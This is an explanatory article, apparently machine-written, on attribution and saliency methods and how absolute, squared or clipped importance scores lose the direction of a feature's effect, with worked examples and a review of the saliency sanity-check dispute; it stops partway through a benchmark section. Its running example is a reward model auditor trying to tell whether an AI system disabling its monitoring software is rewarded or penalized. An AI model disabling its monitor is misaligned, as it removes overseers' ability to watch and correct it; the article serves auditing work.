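# Interpretability methods that report how much a feature matters but not in which direction

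## What the sign of an importance score means and how it gets lost

Interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, often by scoring what contributed to them. A researcher picks one output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog, and computes how much each pixel, word or internal component contributed to it. Some methods give each score a plus or minus sign, which shows whether that part pushed the output up or down. Others give only a magnitude, so a large score shows that the model responds to a feature but not whether the feature raises or lowers the output.

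Someone looking for the dog in the photograph may not notice that the sign is missing. The loss is more serious when the output is a judgement of good and bad. Developers train language models partly with reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score an answer with a single number. The language model is then trained to raise that score. Suppose a reward model responds strongly to whether an AI system has switched off the software that monitors it. An auditor who knows only the strength of the response cannot tell whether switching off the software lowers the score, which would discourage it, or raises the score, which would encourage it.

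### Attribution, gradients and baselines

Such scoring is called attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image for an image classifier or a vector of zeros for a text model. Attribution needs a baseline because when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the baseline as an input to which the model assigns a near-zero score, and the attributions as dividing up the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

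The simplest ingredient of an importance score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the gradient is the feature's weight, while in a deep network it varies from input to input. Plotting the gradient for each pixel of an image gives a saliency map.

A feature's gradient can be zero at an input even when changing that feature from its baseline value changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at an input of x = 2 is 0. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. Here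 the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, the change in the feature is 2, and the attribution is 1, the full change in output. The features' scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness.

### Looking inside the network

The same questions apply to a network's internal parts. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In a reward model, a final linear layer called the reward head computes the reward from the last state of the stream.

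Probes and sparse autoencoders can both be used to analyse the residual stream without changing it. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal activations to test whether they carry some information. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, use both on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their autoencoder splits the residual stream at layer 7 into 32,768 features, and a linear probe on those features tells positive film reviews from negative ones with 76% accuracy.

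Activation patching replaces a component's activation to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component helps process the landmark. Ablation, a cruder method, replaces the activation with zero, which disrupts everything the component does, including its part in recognising that the sentence is English. Patching keeps such things constant because both sentences share them. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies patching to reward models, where the answer people preferred and the answer they rejected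 already form a contrasting pair.

### Three meanings of direction

The sign of an importance score can mean at least three things. The sign of the gradient shows whether more of the feature would raise the output. The sign of the contribution shows whether the feature's actual value raised the output compared with a baseline. The sign of an intervention's effect shows which way the output moved when someone intervened on the model. These signs can differ even in a model with one feature, a weight of 2 and an input of −1, whose output is −2. The gradient is positive, but the contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is negative, and setting the input to 0 raises the output.

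| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would more of the feature raise the output? | gradient | +2 |
| Did the value present raise it, against a baseline of 0? | 2 × (−1 − 0) | −2 |
| Did the value present raise it, against a baseline of −3? | 2 × (−1 + 3) | +4 |
| What does setting the feature to 0 do to the output? | 0 − (−2) | +2 |
| What does adding 1 to the feature do to the output? | 0 − (−2) | +2 |

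A feature can thus have a positive gradient and a negative contribution for the same model and input. Increasing the feature would raise the output, but its value in this input is below the baseline, so it lowers the output relative to the baseline. Moving the baseline to −3 makes the contribution positive without changing the model, so a signed attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

The sign of an intervention's result is also ambiguous. Ablation removes the feature, so the raw change in the output is the feature's contribution with its sign reversed. Steering adds a fixed amount to an activation, so its effect follows the gradient in a linear model like this one. Xie and Al-Moubayed, who ran both, flip the sign of their ablation results before comparing them with attribution scores; without that step, every helpful feature would look harmful.

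The ranking of features, like their signs, can depend on whether a method reports gradients or contributions. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasting total capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions against a baseline of zero are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first ranks much higher. The paper calls the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one. Both are correct, but they measure different things. For an auditor, the gradient is closer to what future training will encourage, while the contribution explains a score the model has already given.

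Measured effects also depend on how the intervention works. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, from denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run changes nothing, because B is still corrupted, so denoising gives A an effect of zero. Corrupting A alone in a clean run does break the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, the pattern reverses. Networks can also contain backup components that compensate when a researcher removes the usual one. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, which reduced the measured effect to roughly 0.3 of its original size but did not change its sign.

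*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out that negative scores mean different things in different methods. In Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing an output among features, a negative score represents a change in the target variable, while in gradient methods it can indicate which way to change the input. Readers should therefore check a method's conventions even when they know which question it addresses.

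### Two rewards with the same importance scores

Suppose two reward models use the same two features of an AI system's behaviour: h, how helpful it was, and d, how far it went in disabling a monitor. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The first reward is R = 1.5h − 2d and the second is R = 1.5h + 2d.

The two rewards would train very different systems. Behaviour with h = 1 and d = 0 scores 1.5 on both. Raising d to 1 lowers the first reward to −0.5 and increases the second to 3.5. Across all behaviour the two rewards have a correlation of −0.28, so behaviour that scores higher on one tends to score slightly lower on the other.

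The signed gradient differs between the two rewards, but its absolute value is 1.5 for helpfulness and 2 for disabling the monitor under both. Permutation importance, a widely used measure for models of any kind, also fails to distinguish them. A researcher computes it by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, so that the feature no longer carries information about each example, and recording how much the prediction error grows. The target here is the reward model's own unshuffled output, so the error starts at zero. Shuffling replaces d with an independent draw d′, which changes the reward by 2(d′ − d) or −2(d′ − d), depending on the reward model. The mean squared change is 4 × 2 = 8 in both cases, because the difference of two independent unit-variance draws has variance 2. The same calculation gives 2.25 × 2 = 4.5 for helpfulness. More generally, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre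 (2013) prove in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, a feature's importance equals 2α²Var(X), where α is its coefficient. Because α is squared, its sign doesn't affect the importance.

| Score (h, then d) | R = 1.5h − 2d | R = 1.5h + 2d |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1.5, −2 | +1.5, +2 |
| Absolute gradient | 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 2 |
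| Permutation importance, squared error | 4.5, 8 | 4.5, 8 |

An auditor who saw only the last two rows would correctly conclude that disabling the monitor affects each reward more than helpfulness does, but couldn't tell that one of the rewards increases when the monitor is disabled.

Permutation importance can expose a reversed sign if the target is a set of labels that are right about the feature in question, but not if the target is the model's own output. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) studies how much a model's accuracy in predicting real outcomes relies on a feature, and notes that scrambling a feature can make a model more accurate. This happens when the model treats a feature and the outcome as positively correlated although they are negatively correlated. Suppose trusted human ratings follow 1.5h − 2d and the auditor measures the second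 reward against them. The ratings and the reward differ by 4d, so the mean squared error is 16. Shuffling d makes the two terms in d independent, which lowers the error to 8, so the importance of d is −8.

### Operations that remove the sign

The sign usually goes in a single line of arithmetic, often for a sensible reason.

- Taking the absolute value is the plainest case. Saliency maps in their original form show the absolute gradient, a step that some saliency software takes by default, and Ancona and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because the step hides the difference between positive and negative evidence. In ordinary regression the corresponding habit is to rank variables by the absolute t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error with the sign dropped, which *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes as a natural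 choice for linear models.
- Squaring does the same and gives large effects extra weight. It enters through squared-error losses, as in the permutation scores above, and through methods that weight features by their squared gradients.
- A vector norm condenses many signed weights into one length. In one of the probes that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained, each feature feeds 32 hidden units through 32 weights, and the cheapest importance score is the length of that weight vector. They could test this score for importance only, since it has no sign to compare with anything.
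- Clipping sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, does so at its last step. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the rationale: the user wants to see only the parts that speak for the chosen class. Clipping would separate the two rewards above, but it would turn the −2 of the first into 0, and a feature that the reward penalizes heavily would look like one it ignores.
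- Variance and standard deviation measure spread. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* scores a variable by how much the model's average prediction varies as that variable runs through its range. A line that falls with slope −2 varies exactly as much as one that rises with slope 2.
- Classifier accuracy never had a sign. A probe that detects monitor-disabling in a reward model's activations with 95% accuracy would show that the information is there. Its accuracy could be the same whether the reward head goes on to add or subtract.
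- Some measures of change in an output have no direction either. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is an example.

KL divergence, which researchers often use in patching experiments, measures how much a patch changes the model's output distribution but not which answer it favours. Suppose a model gives "Rome" and "Paris" a probability of 0.5 each. One patch raises Rome to 0.7, and another lowers it to 0.3. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.087 in both cases. The logit difference, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, changes by +0.85 in the first case and −0.85 in the second. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect negative modules, which are components that work against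 the correct answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends it, because a component that promotes both answers equally does not affect the difference, but still considers KL divergence a reasonable metric. Researchers can also subtract the divergence after a patch from the divergence before it. The sign of the result shows whether the patch brought the model closer to its uncorrupted behaviour, not whether Rome became more likely.

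A method can also lose only part of the sign information, and a negative score may then give false confidence. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) present a method that moves from baseline to input in small steps, as integrated gradients does. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the features in shares that depend on squared gradients. These shares are never negative, so every feature receives the sign of the output change at that step. A feature's final score can still be negative if most of its weight is on steps where the output falls, but Myana, Jha and Wu concede that the sign is coarser than in integrated gradients.

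The first reward above, which penalizes disabling the monitor, shows how coarse this is. If the baseline is zero and the behaviour has h = 2 and d = 1, the reward rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives +3 to helpfulness and −2 to disabling the monitor. The squared-gradient shares are about 0.36 and 0.64 at a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues use for their main tests. Both shares are positive, and the larger one goes to the feature that lowered the reward. Their method is for image classifiers and they do not propose it for this use, but a user who tried it here could not tell from the output that disabling the monitor lowered the reward.

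### What magnitude keeps and averages lose

Signed scores can cancel out when averaged, which is the best argument for reporting magnitude. Let f = x₁·x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is +1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1, so the gradient with respect to x₁, which is x₂, averages to zero. The same is true for x₂. The average signed effect therefore suggests that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output completely. Unsigned scores correctly show that both matter, with an average absolute gradient of 1 and a permutation importance of 2 for each feature.

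Rewards could easily have this form. Let x₁ stand for whether a system turns off a monitor and x₂ for whether an engineer has asked it to. If turning off the monitor raises the reward by 1 when the engineer has asked for it and lowers it by 1 otherwise, the average effect of x₁ is zero, and an auditor who looked only at signed averages would miss the feature. Splitting the cases by x₂ before averaging recovers the effects of +1 and −1. The auditor has to suspect x₂ first, but a large magnitude with a signed average near zero is a good reason to look for such a variable.

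This kind of cancellation also occurs outside neural networks. In *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025), Atkey and Perera trace which inputs of a program affect which outputs. One of their examples totals a purchase of three units and a refund of three units at the same price. The total does not depend on the price, and its derivative with respect to the price is 3 + (−3) = 0. An analysis that records only whether a dependence exists wrongly reports one, because without signs it cannot cancel the two contributions.

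Their compromise is a sign arithmetic with four values: plus, minus, zero and a question mark, which is the sum of a plus and a minus. They apply it to a small program that scores a three-by-three grid, where the centre cell adds to the score directly and also subtracts from it through a product with the cell above. The ordinary derivative for the centre is −1, but only because the cell above contains a 2. The sign arithmetic gives a question mark. It would be useful for someone checking a reward to know that the direction depends on the case, which neither an absolute score nor a signed average can show.

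Experiments by Myana and colleagues also support leaving out one kind of sign. They built a second version of their method that multiplies each share by the sign of the feature's gradient at that step, and compared the two versions on six image networks. The signed version was better at finding the object. The overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object was 0.18 to 0.25, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for the unsigned version. But the signed version was worse on every test of whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction, and less stable under small changes to the image. Myana and colleagues explain that the gradient tends to keep its sign along the path for pixels on the object but flips back and forth for background pixels, so the signed shares of a background pixel cancel to nearly nothing even if the network responds to it. They call the unsigned version a sensitivity map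 and the signed one a coherence map.

This objection applies only to the sign of the gradient at single points along the path, which is noisy. Myana and colleagues themselves call the sign of the finished score clearly meaningful. Noise is still a real obstacle, though. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting the sign of a contribution, although on simpler networks signed scores closely tracked the real changes in output. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* compared several ways of interpreting negative scores and found that for integrated gradients, among other methods, taking absolute values worked best on its chosen measure of relevance.

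Xie and Al-Moubayed tested how averaging affects the direction of attribution scores in language models. They compared scores for single sentences with the same scores averaged over the data set, and checked both against the effects of ablating each feature. They measured the output as the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful", so an effect could be positive or negative. Among features active in a sentence, averaging did not harm the ranking by importance. In the tests with the linear probe, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.29 for the averaged scores and 0.20 for the single-sentence ones. But the averaged scores were worse at predicting direction. Their correlation with the signed effects was −0.31, compared with a weak positive correlation of 0.14 for the single-sentence scores.

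In a further test, they steered 116 features at the last token, which separated the size of the effects more sharply from their direction. Attribution scores from the linear probe correlated with size at 0.26 and with direction at −0.05, while the probe's raw weights correlated with size at 0.10 and with direction at 0.41. The test covered one small model, one task and one pair of words, and none of the correlations is high. Still, a test of importance alone would have passed the attribution scores, which gave almost no information about direction, and rejected the raw weights, which predicted direction best.

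## Absolute gradients on images and the sanity-check dispute

The absolute value became part of image saliency in 2013. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a network's score for one class. They began with a linear classifier, in which every pixel has a fixed weight, and took the size of the weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score. Their saliency map takes four steps:

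1. Choose a class and compute the network's score for it on the image.
2. Run one backward pass to get the derivative of the score with respect to every colour value of every pixel.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.

Suppose the derivatives at one pixel are +0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and +0.1 for blue. The map shows 0.5, the largest absolute value. A second pixel with +0.5 for green and zero for the other colours also gets 0.5, although adding green there would raise the score and adding it at the first pixel would lower it.

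Simonyan and colleagues used the map to find objects, reasoning that the pixels which need the least change to affect the score most should lie on the object. They treated the top 5% of the map as object and the bottom 30% as background, used a colour-based segmentation program to complete the outline, and entered the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on class labels, not object locations.

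The gradient's sign would not have helped much with this task. If a classifier recognises a black dog partly by its colour, brightening the dog's pixels may lower the score for "dog", so the gradient can be negative on the object that supports the class.

Later users kept the absolute value for other purposes. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, returns absolute gradients by default. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, trace the habit to a difference between data sets. Signed gradients seemed to give clearer maps than absolute ones on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits in white on black, but worse maps on ImageNet. Most implementations took the absolute value because ImageNet was the standard test.

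Ancona and colleagues, who left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason, also showed that the missing signs carry information. They set random groups of pixels to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the pixels' signed scores. The two correlated almost perfectly for at least some group sizes, which would be very unlikely if the negative scores were meaningless. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels of a handwritten zero first, the network's score for "zero" went up.

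### Clipping negative evidence

Other methods drop only the negative gradients. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient passes back through a ReLU. In ordinary backpropagation, the gradient stops at any ReLU whose input was negative, because that unit passed nothing forward. Guided Backpropagation also stops it wherever the gradient is negative. A negative gradient belongs to a unit that lowers the output, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show what raises it. The pictures are sharp, but the researchers note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

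Take a network with two inputs, f = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₂), at the point where both inputs are 1.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | −3 |
| Absolute gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 0 |

The second input has the larger effect on the output, yet Guided Backpropagation gives it the score of an input that the network ignores.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) clips at a different point, after combining coarse maps from the network's last convolutional layer. Each map shows where some visual pattern occurs. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues clip because negative regions probably belong to other classes. They found that without clipping, the result sometimes covered more than the desired object. They also describe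 how to recover the discarded part by reversing the sign of the gradient and repeating the other steps. This second map highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

In one example from the Grad-CAM paper, researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps revealed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers could see the direction of the bias from the network's errors on labelled images, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

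Grad-CAM adds up positive and negative contributions, which can cancel, before it sets negative totals to zero. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) presents a variant that discards negative gradients before averaging. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), some software labelled Grad-CAM also does this, so users may not know which version they have.

Removing negative gradients before averaging can change whether a pattern is added to or subtracted from a Grad-CAM map. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the gradients of the "dog" score for a cat-like pattern are −3 at one position and +1 at another. Their average is −1, so Grad-CAM subtracts the pattern from the map for "dog". If the −3 is set to zero before averaging, the average is +0.5 and the pattern is added to the map. Taking absolute values can make the maps for two classes identical. If "dog"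 has a weight of +1 for dog patterns and −1 for cat patterns, and "cat" has the reverse, then taking absolute weights gives both classes the same map.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested whether saliency maps depend on the class being explained. Using VGG-16, a standard image network, they made one map of each photograph for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest, then correlated the two. A method that explains the prediction should give different maps. The correlation was 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM. Taking absolute values before the summation raised it to 0.69 at the same layer and to between 0.94 and 0.99 at earlier layers. The correlation was 0.37 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for plain gradients. For Guided Backpropagation it was 0.99, so the two maps were almost identical.

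A second experiment used photographs with several kinds of object and counted how often the brightest point of a map fell on the object it was meant to explain. For Grad-CAM, this happened in 74.1% of cases. When Khakzar and colleagues used the map for the top class to locate every object, the figure dropped to 48.9%, as it should. With absolute values, the two figures were 60.4% and 58.1%, which suggests that the maps for different classes mostly highlighted the same areas. Keeping the sign did not solve the problem completely, since plain gradients also looked much the same across classes on many images.

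*Grad-CAM++* reports an experiment that supports clipping negative gradients. With negative gradients included, the network's confidence dropped by an average of 32.43% when it was given only the highlighted part of the image, compared with 28.54% for Grad-CAM. But a map that outlined every object in the photograph could also do well on that test, because the highlighted part would still include the object the network was classifying.

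Researchers still disagree about what a negative gradient means. According to *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024), some attribute it to other classes, some think its meaning depends on the data, and some believe it also marks the target object. Huang and Liu take the last view. Their method averages absolute gradients over noisy copies of an image and favours pixels whose gradient varies most between copies. It outperformed seven other gradient-based methods on everyday photographs, skin images and scenes. Huang and Liu designed the measure used in the comparison. It gives higher scores to maps that cover the object with little scatter elsewhere, so it tests whether a map highlights the right place, not whether it shows the direction of a pixel's effect.

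### Explanations of randomized networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the first. After each step, they compared the new explanation with the original by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. They used 200 images per data set, with the Inception v3 network on ImageNet and two smaller networks on MNIST.

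The randomized networks produced explanations that resembled those of the trained ones, both visually and by rank correlation. Guided Backpropagation's explanations did not change, however much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the architecture was responsible, because a convolutional network picks out edges and other simple structure even before training. In earlier work that they cite, a simple classifier trained on the features of an untrained network reached 2% test error on MNIST.

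This was a serious charge, because a map that stays the same when the learned weights are erased cannot show what the network learned in training.

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in defence of integrated gradients, which they had introduced with a colleague the year before. They traced the result for that method to the analysis taking the absolute value of every score and counting black pixels. Both choices matter because the method's last step multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which does not depend on the network. With a black baseline, that difference is zero at every black pixel, so those pixels, nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, score zero whether the network is trained or random. Even the hole in a handwritten 0 scores zero, although filling it in might change the prediction.

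Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. When no score is negative, the black pixels rank below all the others in both lists. For two lists that share a fraction p of zeros and are otherwise unrelated, the expected correlation is 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²). This gives 0.86 when half the entries are zero, consistent with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found by simulation. At 80% zeros it gives 0.98, so the rankings from almost any two networks would have looked similar.

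When the scores keep their signs, the zeros fall in the middle of each ranking. A pixel ranked above the zeros in one list is then equally likely to rank above or below them in the other, so the shared zeros no longer create a correlation. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images using signed scores and including black pixels, and the correlation between the scores from the trained and randomized networks fell to 0.0.

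They also tried absolute values on only the non-black pixels. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off near 0.4.

| Scores | Pixels | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | all | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute | non-black only | about 0.4 |
| Signed | all | 0.0 |

The plateau arises because integrated gradients multiplies by the input. When the weights are random, each score is in effect the pixel's brightness times a random number that differs between the networks. The brightness is the same for both, so a bright pixel tends to have a large absolute score in both and a faint pixel a small one. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this by multiplying the same images by independent random numbers, and the average correlation was 0.424, so the plateau is roughly what chance produces. If the signs are kept, a bright pixel is as likely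 to have a large negative score as a large positive one, and the correlation disappears.

The absolute scores did depend on the learned weights, but the black pixels and the shared brightness hid this. The pictures also hid changes in the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the randomization went on. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero along with the network's score for the digit, but viewers could not see this because the software rescales every picture to full brightness. Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method and one data set. They did not claim that explanation methods are trustworthy, and they agreed that researchers need to learn more about how people read these pictures.

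### The second round

Later that year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported rank correlations both with and without absolute values. For integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input, the signed correlation went to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, both methods still gave maps that resembled the originals. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. On a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after randomization.

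Adebayo and colleagues thus confirmed the numerical point and kept their warning about visual inspection. In the integrated-gradients maps of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of the network. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks had memorised the answers and could only guess on new images. Their maps differed from the originals, particularly in sign, but the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues argued that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

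The two groups' results are compatible. The signs of integrated gradients changed when the weights changed, while much of what a viewer saw in an unsigned map came from the image. Someone comparing two networks by their unsigned maps could easily conclude that the networks were equivalent when they had learned different things.

However, a sign that changes with the weights is not necessarily correct. Random numbers would pass the test too, a central objection that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*. They prove that maps of unrelated noise get some of the best possible scores on a common measure of image similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help explain why gradient methods do so well on this test.

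They also object that the randomization starts at the top, which leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change further up can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so the class scores remain correlated with their original values even when that layer is random. In tests that blurred parts of the image and recorded the effect on the output, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomization test.

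Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The map for a random network that responds to the digit will highlight it, and so will a correct map for a trained network, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than a similarity score, but the examples are hard to reconcile with the view that the method never depends on the weights.

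These criticisms weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they do not affect the arithmetic of the MNIST exchange. Binder and colleagues themselves cite the use of unsigned scores as one of the test's faults.

### Separate positive and negative maps

Llorente and colleagues tested whether the sign of an image gradient is informative. They split the saliency map into a positive map, which shows pixels where a brighter value should raise the score of the predicted class, and a negative map, which shows pixels where a darker value should. They then blacked out pixels in the order given by the positive map, or turned them white in the order given by the negative map, and recorded how many images kept their original prediction. They did the same with the ordinary unsigned map. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a lower number means the map was better at identifying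 influential pixels. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Black: unsigned | Black: positive | White: unsigned | White: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Small network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
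| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The signed maps did better in all twelve comparisons. In the black test, the improvement was 39% to 52% for the four networks that Llorente and colleagues trained from scratch, and about 25% for the two pretrained networks, which were also the most accurate. Maps that kept only the pixels where the predicted class had a larger gradient than every other class never beat the simple positive maps in the black test, though the researchers had expected them to do better.

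Part of the advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. Blacking out a pixel lowers its value, and the positive map selects the pixels where a lower value should reduce the score. The unsigned map ranks pixels with gradients of +3 and −3 equally, although darkening the first should lower the score and darkening the second should raise it, so the two effects tend to cancel. Still, the advantage would not have appeared if the signs had been noise, and it appeared on every network, even though turning a pixel black or white is a far larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes.

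These maps still show the sign of each pixel's gradient, not the sign of its contribution to the score. If darker fur raises the score for "dog", the gradients on a black dog's fur are negative, so the dog appears in the negative map even though it is the reason for the prediction.

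## Benchmarks on which unsigned scores do better

Unsigned scores have performed best in several large comparisons of saliency methods. The best known uses remove and retrain (ROAR), a procedure that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced to fix a flaw in the usual deletion test.

In a deletion test, a researcher erases the pixels that a method ranks highest and records how far the network's accuracy falls. But the gaps themselves may also lower accuracy, because the network was trained only on intact photographs. When Hooker and colleagues erased a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived.

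ROAR therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Train a network on the original images and use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues did this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
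4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

If features are removed in order of importance, a better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the useful ones.

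They then tested saliency methods on ImageNet, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They compared the methods with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the trained network.

Three of the methods average over noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image, computes the gradient, repeats this (15 times in these experiments) and takes the mean. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Of the three, only SmoothGrad can give negative scores. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels were removed, so a lower number means a better ranking.

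| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

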